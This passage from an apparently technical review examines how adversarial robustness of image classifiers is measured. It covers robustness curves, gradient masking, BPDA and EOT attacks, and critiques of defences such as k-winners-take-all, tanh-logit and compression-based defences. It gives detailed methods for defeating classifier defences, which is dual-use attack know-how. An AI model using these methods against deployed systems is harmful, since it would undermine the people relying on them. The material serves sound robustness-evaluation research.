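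Robust accuracy at a single budget can mislead, because the ranking can change with the budget, as Scionis and colleagues found. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) states that, for any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second.

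A fair comparison plots robust accuracy across the full range of perturbation budgets. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) defined such a curve using the error rate, which is one minus accuracy, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used such curves to measure robustness. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy stays above zero even with an unlimited budget, the evaluator has applied the attack incorrectly.

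It is tempting to reduce the curve to a single number again by taking the area beneath it. If the network classifies every unperturbed image correctly, that area is exactly the mean distance:

area = ∫ (share of images with distance > ε) dε = mean distance

The area under the curve is 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B, which gives the same misleading ranking. It helps to measure the area only up to the largest budget that matters in practice. Up to ε = 0.5, the area is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, which ranks B higher.

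### Adding adversarial training

Anyone who needs a robust image classifier today would probably use adversarial training, so a useful architectural change should improve an adversarially trained network too. Gains on ordinary networks don't always carry over. Rosar Kos Lassance's penalty increased accuracy under PGD more than fourfold on an ordinary network, though from a very low base. Adding it to PGD training raised accuracy only from 32.78% to 33.72% at the usual attack budget of 8/255. This fits Paiton and colleagues' finding that training affected the decision boundary much more than architecture did.

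If the adversarial training doesn't work, the baseline is too easy for the architectural change to beat. Liu and colleagues trained their networks on examples from FGSM, a single-step attack. The ordinary network then kept 78.96% accuracy under FGSM but 7.96% under BIM, slightly less than it had kept without adversarial training, so it had learned to resist only the single-step attack. SphereConv kept 35.07% under BIM. The new operation may have prevented some of this failure, but the comparison doesn't show that it would help a network trained on a stronger attack.

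Suresh and colleagues' ImageNet test has the same weakness. They trained a ResNet-50 with one-step PGD, and it kept 42.36% accuracy under FGSM but 1.05% under AutoAttack. With the new first layer, it kept 52.95% under AutoAttack. They also cite another team's adversarially trained ResNet-50, which kept 24.32%. The gain over that network is about 29 points, compared with 52 over their own baseline. A 29-point gain is still large, although the two teams' training may have differed in other ways.

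*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varied how sharply an adjustable activation function bends, measured by the largest absolute value of its second derivative. Robustness was highest when this value was between about 4 and 10. This held for two residual networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10, and for three methods of adversarial training. The proposed explanation is that a function that bends too little limits what the network can represent, while one that bends too much makes the loss change too sharply.

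*RCR-AF* (2025) compared a new activation function, which is smooth and never decreases, with ReLU and two other common functions. The new function gave higher clean accuracy after ordinary training and better results against AutoAttack after adversarial training. *NERO-Net* (2026) reviews other work, which found that making the last stage of a wide residual network narrower and shallower can improve robustness, and that the benefit of an activation function depends on other training choices, such as the amount of weight decay.

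*NERO-Net* also objects to studying only adversarially trained networks, because the training makes it difficult to see what the architecture contributes. The objection is reasonable, and the simplest answer is to test the original and altered networks with both ordinary and adversarial training, which makes four networks in all. Comparing the two with ordinary training shows what the change does by itself, and comparing the two with adversarial training shows whether the change adds anything to the best-known defence.

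## How can an attack fail on a network that is not robust?

An attack that follows gradients can fail even when adversarial examples lie close to the input, because the gradients don't lead to them. Researchers call this gradient masking. Some defences, such as k-winners-take-all, are designed to cause it, and others cause it by accident. It can also occur in networks that have no defence.

### Three kinds of bad gradient

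Researchers usually distinguish vanishing, shattered and random gradients. The two-input classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 can illustrate all three. Its decision boundary is at a distance of 1 from the point (1, 1), and its gradient is (3, 4) everywhere.

- Vanishing gradients occur where the output is so flat that its slope is close to zero. Passing f through tanh(10f), as in the earlier example, has this effect.
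- Shattered gradients occur where the output jumps or ripples, so the slope at one point is a poor guide to the trend. Adding 0.01 sin(1000x₁) to f moves the boundary by at most 0.002. But the slope along x₁ now swings between −7 and 13, and it has the wrong sign at about 40% of points. Where it is −7, DeepFool's first step raises the score from 5 to about 5.4 instead of lowering it to zero.
- Random gradients occur when the network behaves a little differently on every run. If the ripple is 0.01 sin(1000x₁ + φ), with a new random φ each time, the classifications hardly change but the attacker gets a different gradient on every run.

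### How a flat output misleads DeepFool

DeepFool's first step on a two-class network has length |f|/‖∇f‖. Multiplying f by a constant leaves this unchanged, but passing f through a tanh does not. Let

g(x) = tanh(c f(x))

As before, the boundary doesn't move. By the chain rule, the gradient becomes

∇g = c ∇f / cosh²(cf)

and DeepFool's first step now has length

|g| / ‖∇g‖ = |tanh(cf)| cosh²(cf) / (c‖∇f‖) = sinh(2c|f|) / (2c‖∇f‖)

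The gap between two softmax probabilities, discussed earlier, is the case c = 0.5. The table gives the distance that DeepFool reports, ignoring the 2% overshoot, for an input at distance 1 from a flat boundary. At that input, f and the length of its gradient are both 1.

| c | Reported distance |
|---|---|
| No tanh | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 1,100 |
| 10 | None: in 32-bit arithmetic the gradient rounds to zero |

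DeepFool stops after this step because the step has crossed the boundary. The step points in the right direction, so a line search back towards the input would find the true distance of 1. But many evaluators count an attack as successful only if its perturbation is within a budget. With a budget of 1.5, DeepFool would fail at c = 1, and the evaluator would record the input as robust.

A line search is less help when there are many classes and the network applies a tanh to each logit. If zₖ is the logit of a rival class and z₀ that of the current one, DeepFool follows

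(1 − tanh²(zₖ)) ∇zₖ − (1 − tanh²(z₀)) ∇z₀

The two factors in brackets can differ by many orders of magnitude, so the tanh can change the direction of the step as well as its length.

### A defence with a flat output

In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022) proposed a network of this kind as a defence. They applied a tanh or a sigmoid to each logit before the softmax. During training they divided the logits by a temperature of 20 for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10, and they removed this division after training. For CIFAR-10, that amounts to raising c from 1 to 50.

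They compared the result with an ordinary network and with defensive distillation, an older defence that also uses a high temperature during training but not afterwards, and has no tanh. The table gives the attacks' success rates on CIFAR-10. FGSM and BIM had an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, and the other attacks had an ℓ2 budget of 0.798.

| Attack | Ordinary | Distilled | With tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.38% | 13.88% | 1.64% |
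| BIM | 93.53% | 15.01% | 0.95% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100% | 1.36% |
| DeepFool | 99.98% | 99.76% | 0.87% |

The results roughly match what the derivation predicts. Dropping the temperature of the distilled network multiplies its logits by a constant, which cancels in DeepFool's formula. DeepFool still succeeded almost every time on that network, but it almost always failed with the tanh.

Tuna and colleagues attribute DeepFool's failure to the extra nonlinearity at the output, because DeepFool treats a network as linear. They are probably right, but the failure is not evidence that the network is robust. The nonlinearity is a tanh, which keeps the logits in the same order, so apart from rounding it leaves the decision boundaries where they were. An attacker could remove it and run DeepFool on the logits underneath. Tuna and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the whole network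 but attacks it without changing it.

Their evidence does not rule out masking, and they write that the method will "zero out (mask)" the gradients. Two of their results are also warning signs. BIM, which takes 20 steps, did worse than the single-step FGSM, and doubling the budget raised DeepFool's success rate only from 0.87% to 0.89%. They ran no black-box, transferred or unlimited attack, although they mention Square Attack, a gradient-free method, as a way to break defences that mask gradients. Training with the tanh may also have moved the boundaries, for better or worse, which would be easy to check by attacking the logits directly.

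### Masking in ordinary networks

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of undefended classifier to label bubbles on scanned ballots as marked or blank. The task is easy, and some of the networks made extremely confident predictions. For one image, a ResNet-20 gave logits of 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The softmax probability of "blank" should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer rounded it to 0 and the probability of "marked" to 1.

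The usual training loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient proportional to the difference between the network's output probabilities and the correct answer. Here the probabilities and the correct answer were both exactly (1, 0), so the gradient was zero. A similar image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1. Its probability of "blank" was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which the computer could represent, so the gradient was not zero.

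On a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, PGD's first gradient was zero for all 1,000 bubble images that the researchers tested. They fixed this by replacing cross-entropy with the difference between the two logits, which avoids the softmax. The table gives accuracy with each loss under APGD, the version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically. The "mixed" training data also included ambiguous marks.

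| Network and training data | Loss | ε = 4/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | Logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, mixed | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, mixed | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, mixed | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
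| VGG-16, mixed | Logit difference | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

With a budget of ε = 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so no network should keep 100% accuracy. The ResNet-20 trained on mixed data also became more accurate against the cross-entropy attack as the budget grew, although a larger budget can only help a competent attacker.

A network that masks its gradients can still be robust at some budgets. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles had useless gradients under cross-entropy, yet it resisted the repaired attack almost perfectly up to 16/255. Running DeepFool on the logits would have avoided this fault because the attack would have bypassed the softmax.

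Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to see masking in undefended classifiers. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) describe a related problem in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*. They estimate the size of a network's decision boundary by sampling many points and using FGSM to check whether the boundary passes close to each one. When they trained networks well beyond the point of lowest test loss, points away from the boundary increasingly had gradients so tiny that the computer often returned zero. FGSM then became much less effective except near the training data, and they recommend a different attack for points farther from the data. If FGSM misses a nearby boundary, their method underestimates the boundary's size, which could make the network look simpler than it is.

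An evaluator who compares an altered network with an ordinary one should check the gradients of both. If only the ordinary network masks its gradients, the comparison will understate the benefit of the alteration.

### Replacing or averaging the gradient

Attackers have two standard ways around bad gradients. One is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2018 for networks that contain a step with no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real network forwards to get its output, then replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient on the backward pass.

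Suppose the two-input classifier first rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. Rounding moves a point by at most 0.07, so the boundary is still about 1 away from (1, 1). But the score now changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Since a rounded number is close to the original, the attacker can ignore the rounding on the backward pass. The gradient is then (3, 4) again, and the attack can proceed. The same method would work on the tanh defence.

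Expectation over transformation (EOT) is for networks that behave randomly. The attacker runs the network K times on the same input and averages the gradients:

average gradient = (1/K) Σ ∇L(x, y; φₖ)

where φₖ stands for the random choices on run k. In the example with the random ripple, the slope along x₁ has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 7. A single gradient is nearly useless. Averaging 50 reduces the standard deviation to 1, and averaging 200 reduces it to 0.5. The cost rises in proportion to K, so it is tempting to use too few runs.

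Neither method is guaranteed to work. BPDA needs a good approximation, and EOT needs enough runs for the noise to average out.

### What the usual checks catch and miss

Several checks can reveal a broken attack. Carlini and colleagues list most of the checks below, along with many others, and warn that a completely ineffective defence could probably pass every check on their list.

An attack with no limit on the perturbation should reduce accuracy to zero, but on some of the ballot networks it did not. This check catches severe masking but misses milder cases. For example, with tanh(f), DeepFool crosses the boundary when the perturbation is unlimited, so it passes the check, but it overstates the distance to the boundary by 80%.

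If doubling an attack's number of steps lowers the network's accuracy, the original attack stopped too early. If the accuracy stays the same, the gradients may be too poor for extra steps to help. Restarting from random points helps when the loss is flat only around the original input. Mahmood and colleagues point out that zero gradients were so common in their networks that an attack could still encounter one after a random start.

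**Black-box and transferred attacks.** If an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients finds adversarial examples that the white-box attack missed, that is strong evidence of gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, since such cases may not show up in an average.

The check is uninformative when both kinds of attack fail. Some gradient-free attacks, such as SPSA, estimate a direction from small changes in the scores, so they can fail on a network whose scores barely change. The tanh defence could defeat them for this reason. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label, so it avoids this problem but requires many more queries. Networks with random behaviour tend to defeat gradient-free attacks, whether they use scores or only labels. A transferred attack can fail because the substitute model is too different from the defended network,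 so the two should be as similar as possible.

Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. If any of them succeeds where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack is inadequate. A failed random search is very weak evidence of robustness, because perturbations that cause errors are rare. If one perturbation in a billion causes an error, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding one.

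**Gradients against finite differences.** The evaluator moves the input a small distance η in both directions along a unit vector v and measures the slope:

[L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / 2η

This finite difference should equal v · ∇L. A mismatch can reveal a programming error or a shattered gradient, but the result depends on η. For example, at a point where the rippled classifier's slope along x₁ is −7, the finite difference with η = 0.0001 is also about −7, so there is no mismatch. With η = 0.01, it is about 3.5, which is much closer to the true trend of 3. On a completely flat output, both quantities are zero and therefore match, so the evaluator also needs to check the length of the gradient.

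### A defence that passed one check and failed the rest

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) applied many of these checks to a family of defences that compress and decompress an image before passing it to an ordinary ImageNet classifier, in the hope of removing the perturbation. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The transferred attack ran PGD on the classifier alone, and the white-box attack ran it through the compression as well. One version of BPDA ignored the compression on the backward pass, and the other used a U-Net, a neural network trained to imitate the compression.

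| Compression method | No attack | Transferred | White-box | BPDA, ignoring compression | BPDA, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior, a neural compression model, seemed robust to the white-box attack. Increasing the attack from 10 steps to 400 made no difference, so a test of convergence alone would have supported the defence. But the transferred attack, which used only the bare classifier, reduced accuracy far more, and BPDA with the U-Net reduced it to 1%. Hyperprior's gradients helped the white-box attack no more than random vectors did. After 400 steps, accuracy was 78.9% with the real gradients and 79.2% when Räber and colleagues replaced them with random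 vectors.

CRDR is another neural compression model, with a setting that controls how realistic its output looks. At high realism, it generates plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to replace what compression removed. The white-box attack worked better than BPDA against CRDR, so CRDR did not show Hyperprior's most obvious sign of masking. An evaluator using only BPDA would have overestimated CRDR's robustness, and one using only the white-box attack would have overestimated Hyperprior's.

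CRDR's measured accuracy depended heavily on the number of attack steps. On a sample of 5,000 images, accuracy at high realism fell from 36.1% with 10 steps to 23.3% with 50, 20.8% with 100 and 19.2% with 400. The main comparison used 10 steps, so it gave nearly twice the accuracy measured with 400.

Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes an image genuinely harder to attack. After 400 steps, high-realism CRDR kept 31% of its original accuracy and the low-realism version kept 17%, so the advantage persisted under the longer attack. They give a weaker argument against masking when they say that resistance at small budgets is more likely to be real because the attack succeeds at large ones. The tanh example is a counterexample, since DeepFool succeeds there with a budget of 2 but fails with a budget of 1.5, although the true distance is 1.

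They also plotted how the loss varies around an image. It varied about six times as much with CRDR as with the bare classifier, but about equally at both realism settings. This suggests that both versions mask gradients to some extent and that realism does not worsen the masking. All six attacks in their main comparison used PGD, which relies on gradients, so a gradient-free attack would be worth adding. For now, 19.2% is best read as an upper bound.

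Two of their other results count against compression as a defence. They found that repeated compression, which some of them had promoted in earlier work, seemed robust mostly because of masking. When they put high-realism CRDR in front of 11 already robust classifiers, all 11 became less accurate.

### Gradients that disagree by design

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) proposes a defence that puts four small filters in front of an existing classifier and applies one at random on each run. It trains the filters so that the gradients through them point in different directions, which makes it harder for an attacker to combine the gradients. The paper argues that this is not gradient masking because every filter is differentiable and the gradients don't disappear. But gradients that vary at random can also make an attack fail, and the defence deliberately increases that variation.

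Their main BPDA attack averaged five runs per step. With a vision transformer and a budget of 4/255, it left 64.17% accuracy under PGD, while EOT without BPDA left 56.74%. The filters already have usable gradients, so replacing them with an approximation only made the attack weaker. In a further test they increased the number of runs in EOT:

| Budget | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
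| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

Accuracy was still falling at 20 runs, so the attack had not converged and the headline accuracy figures are too high. Guesmi and Shafique acknowledge that the last increase in the number of runs still made a difference at larger budgets. Because there are only four filters, an attacker could do better with less computation by calculating the gradient through each one and taking the exact average, instead of sampling. If the network picks filters independently and with equal probability, five random runs miss at least one filter 77% of the time.

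Guesmi and Shafique also compared gradients with finite differences and took the small mismatch as evidence against masking. The median gradient had a length of 1.67, and the median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on η. However, they measured the slopes along random directions, and an image of the usual size for this network has 150,528 values. A gradient of length 1.67 then has a typical slope of only 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004, in a random direction, so the mismatch was at least as large as the typical slope. Measuring along the gradient itself, where the slope should be 1.67, would have been a much more sensitive test.

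The plot of DRIFT's loss has a similar weakness. It shows a smooth surface, but only along two random directions, and the loss hardly changes in random directions anyway. AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, reduced the transformer's accuracy to 54.90% with EOT. Gradient-free attacks do poorly on random networks, so this result is also weak evidence of robustness. DRIFT may provide some real robustness, since accuracy at 4/255 was still 38.57% in the strongest test, but the checks don't establish how much.

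### When a stronger attack does less damage

Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked EMS-YOLO, a spiking neural network (one whose units either fire or stay silent) that finds objects in photographs and draws a box around each. They measured its accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. PGD with 10 steps and a budget of 8/255 reduced the mAP by 92.0%, from 0.528 to 0.042, but removed only 29.0% of the detections. Nearly all the remaining boxes were wrong. APGD with 100 steps removed 89.0% of the detections but reduced the mAP by slightly less, 89.4%.

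A stronger attack that does less damage is a common sign of masking. Kang and Baek give three reasons for rejecting that explanation:

- Perturbations made on other detectors had almost no effect on EMS-YOLO, whereas masking often lets transferred attacks beat white-box ones.
- A modified attack that also disturbed the internal state of the spiking units had an effect on EMS-YOLO but not on three other spiking detectors.
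- The share of detections removed rose steadily with the number of steps.

The transfer result is weak evidence because the other detectors encode images differently from EMS-YOLO and use different units, which makes them poor substitutes for it. The modified attack increased the drop in mAP from 92.0% to 94.4%, a difference of about 0.013 in mAP, but the mAP without any attack varied by up to 0.03 between runs. The steady rise in removed detections is more convincing, since an attack with useless gradients would not keep improving.

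A simpler explanation for the odd result may be that both attacks minimise the total confidence of the detections, not the mAP. APGD reduced that confidence far more than 10-step PGD did, but this is no strong reason to expect it to produce the lower mAP. The gradients can be informative, as Kang and Baek maintain, even if the attack has not found the perturbation that does the most harm.

EMS-YOLO is clearly not robust, because even the weaker attack nearly destroyed its accuracy. It is less certain that this type of network fails in a distinctive way, as Kang and Baek claim, by still producing detections but getting them wrong. That pattern was strong when the attack ran for 10 steps but had almost disappeared with APGD. Kang and Baek acknowledge that they have not run query-based attacks or the full AutoAttack. An attack that aims directly to cause wrong labels and misplaced boxes would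 also help to show whether the pattern is due to the network or to stopping the attack early.

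## What happened to a defence built to break the gradient?

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposed an activation function that makes a network's output jump when its input changes slightly, to deny attackers a usable gradient. In the paper's tests, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) networks withstood attacks better than ReLU networks with every training method tried. In 2020, the year the paper was presented at the ICLR conference, Tramèr and colleagues attacked two of the networks again and reduced their accuracy to almost zero.

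### Keeping only the largest outputs

ReLU treats each unit of a layer separately. k-WTA compares all of the layer's outputs, keeps the k largest unchanged and sets the rest to zero:

φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest outputs, and 0 otherwise

Layers differ in size, so the designer chooses a sparsity ratio γ instead of a fixed k. A layer with N outputs keeps γN of them, rounded down. In a convolutional layer, N includes every position in every channel, so a layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 positions has 65,536 outputs and keeps 6,553 when γ is 0.1.

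A small example shows how the output can jump. Suppose a network has a single input x and a layer of four units, with outputs 5, 2 − x, 2 − 2x and −1. The activation keeps the two largest. The next unit computes a score by summing the activation's outputs with weights 1, 3, −3 and 1. The sign of the score determines the class.

| x | Outputs of the layer | Winners | Score with k-WTA | Score with ReLU |
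|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5, 1.995, 1.99, −1 | First and second | 10.985 | 5.015 |
| −0.005 | 5, 2.005, 2.01, −1 | First and third | −1.03 | 4.985 |

Moving x by 0.01 swaps one winner for another. The k-WTA score falls by 12 and the label changes, while the ReLU score falls by only 0.03.

In general, when unit j replaces unit i among the winners, the next unit's score jumps by

(wⱼ − wᵢ) y*

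where y* is the value at which the two units tie. Here that is (−3 − 3) × 2 = −12. If the layer keeps fewer winners, the tie happens at a higher value, so a lower γ produces bigger jumps.

### Dense jumps in the input, sparse jumps in the weights

Xiao and colleagues proved that such jumps are very common in a wide enough layer. Their theorem covers one layer with random weights and no bias terms. Multiplying the whole input by a positive constant never changes the winners of such a layer, so only the part of a perturbation at right angles to the input matters. If the layer is wide enough, then with very high probability every input that differs from x by more than a small amount in this sense has a different set of winners. The width l has to satisfy

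l ≥ C · (m/γβ) · log(m/γβ)

where m is the number of input values, C is an unspecified constant, and β is the square of the perpendicular change divided by the square of the input's length.

For a CIFAR-10 image, with γ at 0.1 and a perturbation a tenth as long as the image, m/γβ is about 3 million and the width the theorem requires is about 46 million times C. Real layers are far narrower, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested. Their plots are better evidence that those networks also jump often.

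The output also jumps when the weights change, which might have made training impossible. Xiao and colleagues argue that these jumps are sparse because a network has far more weights than an image has pixels. A second theorem supports the argument. If no two training inputs point in the same direction and the layer is wide enough, then with high probability no two share any winners. Training can then adjust the weights for one example with almost no effect on the others.

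In practice the sets of winners overlap. But a small change to the weights changes the winners for only a few training examples, and the training loss is a sum over all the examples, so it changes fairly smoothly.

The networks did train, though slowly when γ was 0.2 or less. To reach a γ of 0.1 without adversarial training, Xiao and colleagues trained at 0.2 for 50 passes through the data and then lowered γ by 0.005 every two passes. The resulting ResNet-18 classified 89.3% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.9% for the ReLU version.

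### The case for hiding adversarial examples

Xiao and colleagues cited work suggesting that accurate classifiers always have some adversarial examples, and aimed to make these examples "evasive rather than eliminated".

Xiao and colleagues knew that attackers had beaten several defences that hide gradients, but argued that k-WTA should fare better. Attackers had beaten random defences by averaging over many runs, but k-WTA is not random. They had also used BPDA to beat defences with a non-differentiable step, but BPDA needs a smooth approximation, and Xiao and colleagues knew of none for a k-WTA network. Even if one existed for a single activation, they argued, an attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would quickly accumulate.

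This argument is about how hard the search is for particular attacks. It gives no reason to think that k-WTA moves the decision boundary farther from the input, and in the four-unit example the boundary is much closer with k-WTA. With ReLU, x has to fall to −1.67 before the label changes, but with k-WTA it only has to fall below zero.

### The original tests

Xiao and colleagues compared k-WTA with ReLU on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They kept everything else in the network the same. On CIFAR-10 they used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, and four white-box attacks:

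- PGD with 40 steps
- Carlini-Wagner with up to 20 steps for each of five values of its constant
- DeepFool with 20 steps
- the momentum iterative method (MIM), a relative of PGD that carries over part of each step's direction to the next, with 20 steps

They also transferred PGD examples from a separate VGG-19 network. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with γ at 0.1 for the k-WTA versions.

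| Network | No attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | MIM | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.3% | 27.9% | 55.6% | 13.1% | 62.6% |
| ReLU, adversarially trained | 83.5% | 46.3% | 43.6% | 46.8% | 45.9% | 71.0% |
| k-WTA, adversarially trained | 78.9% | 51.4% | 64.4% | 70.4% | 50.7% | 73.4% |

Xiao and colleagues based their main comparison on the most damaging white-box attack for each network. By that measure, k-WTA raised accuracy from 0% to 13.1% without adversarial training and from 43.6% to 50.7% with it. Gains were similar with two other forms of adversarial training and two other architectures, DenseNet-121 and a WideResNet. On SVHN, accuracy rose from 0% to 10.2% without adversarial training and from 42.7% to 56.9% with it. The largest gain was on MNIST, where an ordinary k-WTA network had 62.2% accuracy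 under PGD with a budget of 0.3 and the ReLU network had 0%.

They also checked whether black-box attacks did more damage than white-box ones, a sign of gradient masking. They made PGD examples on ReLU and k-WTA networks, including independently trained copies of each target, and tested them on the targets. The most damaging of these black-box attacks left the ordinary k-WTA network with 61.2% accuracy, while the white-box attack MIM left it with 13.1%, so they did not find this sign.

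Examples made on k-WTA networks also transferred poorly to ReLU networks. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of network have largely separate adversarial examples. But PGD may often have fooled the k-WTA network by happening to cross one of its jumps, which another network would not have in the same place. Poor transfer would then be weak evidence of where either network's other adversarial examples lie.

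### Why DeepFool's results meant so little

k-WTA raised the ordinary network's accuracy by 54 percentage points under DeepFool but by only 13 under PGD. On SVHN, the ordinary k-WTA network had 92.6% accuracy without an attack, 88.7% under DeepFool and 10.2% under PGD.

The four-unit example shows how this can happen. At x = 0.005, the k-WTA score is 10.985 and its slope is −3. The boundary is 0.005 to the left, but DeepFool extrapolates the slope and moves 3.66 to the right. There, the fourth unit has replaced the second among the winners and the score is constant at 4, so the gradient is zero and DeepFool has no next step. On the ReLU version, DeepFool finds the boundary at −1.67 in one step.

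An evaluator would record that k-WTA had made this input impossible to attack, although k-WTA had brought the boundary more than 300 times closer to the input.

DeepFool's formula, |f|/‖∇f‖, is useful only if the linear approximation holds most of the way to the boundary. In a k-WTA network, it holds only until the set of winning units changes. The gradient gives the slope of the current piece but not the size or direction of the jump at its edge. A line search can't fix this, because the attack may have moved in the wrong direction from the start.

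PGD uses the same local gradients, but it probably did better than DeepFool because it takes many small steps from a random starting point and so has more chances to land on the wrong side of a jump. This explanation also fits AttackBench's results for k-WTA, where DDN, which crosses the decision boundary repeatedly, far outscored DeepFool.

### Smoothing over the jumps

Tramèr and colleagues chose k-WTA for re-evaluation because it took gradient masking to an extreme. Earlier work had treated masking as a fundamental flaw, so a defence that succeeded through masking would have overturned that view.

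They identified several gaps in the original tests:

- Xiao and colleagues had assumed that gradient-based attacks are always stronger than black-box attacks, so their only black-box tests were transfers. They ran no attack that queries the k-WTA network for its scores or labels.
- Transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Both of the main CIFAR-10 claims were near or below that level.
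- The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without repeated restarts, which can often lower accuracy by ten points or more.
- DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner were minimising the ℓ2 norm, while the budget was in the ℓ∞ norm.
- There was no plot of accuracy against the size of the perturbation, which might have exposed the masking.

Tramèr and colleagues took the released CIFAR-10 networks with γ set to 0.1 and first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss swung up and down without improving reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest along a random direction from an image. The gap alternated between nearly level stretches and jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the image, about a thirtieth of the attack budget.

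This led them to hypothesise that the jumps create adversarial examples where an ordinary network would be confidently correct, as happens in the four-unit example. They also hypothesised that the trend over a wider area could still lead to those examples, even though the gradient at any single point was useless.

To find the trend, they sampled 20,000 points around the current image at each step, using normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. They planned the attack as a black-box one that estimates the gradient from differences between the network's outputs. The usual estimate of this kind is

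g(x) = (1/Mσ²) Σ [L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)] δ

where M is the number of points, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the sum covers M/2 random perturbations δ, each used in both directions. (The formula printed in their paper instead averages the network's own gradients at these points.)

In the four-unit example, the local slope at x = 0.005 is −3, which sends an attack the wrong way. With noise of standard deviation 1, the difference formula gives a slope of about +6, because it includes the jump of 12 at zero. Averaging only the local slopes gives about +1.5. Both estimates send the attack left, where it immediately crosses the boundary.

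Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack for 100 steps on each network:

| ResNet-18 with k-WTA | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the smoothed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

(They give 50.0% as the original figure for the second network, slightly below the 50.7% in Xiao and colleagues' own table.)

The attack needs about 2 million evaluations per image, a thousand times AttackBench's limit, but it doesn't need a smooth substitute for k-WTA. Xiao and colleagues may have been right that nobody could build one, a question Tramèr and colleagues left open, but the defence still failed.

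### What was left of the robustness

The original attacks measured how much local gradient information k-WTA removed, not the distance to the decision boundary. For the ordinary network, the new result doesn't show whether k-WTA moved the boundary, because the ReLU version also had 0% accuracy at this budget. A minimum-norm attack using the smoothed gradient could resolve this.

k-WTA clearly harmed the adversarially trained network. The ReLU version kept 43.6% accuracy under the strongest of Xiao and colleagues' white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues don't report running the smoothed attack on it, but averaging gradients should give no special advantage against a network whose gradients already guide attacks well. The adversarially trained network in the first section, without k-WTA, kept 44.04% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training alone therefore gives substantial robustness at this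 budget, and adding k-WTA removed nearly all of it.

The likely reason is that adversarial training also depends on an attack. Xiao and colleagues trained on examples from 8-step PGD, which follows the same useless gradients. If the attack used in training rarely finds the most harmful perturbations, the network doesn't learn to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues found that several other defences also weakened adversarial training in this way.

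They retested only ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with one value of γ and one form of adversarial training. The results for SVHN, MNIST and the other training methods have not been directly challenged, but they came from the same kinds of attack and deserve little confidence.

The re-evaluation was consistent with the theorems and confirmed that the networks are full of jumps. Xiao and colleagues were also right that such networks can learn to classify ordinary images well, but it was a mistake to infer robustness from the jumps.

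### An attack that never used the gradient

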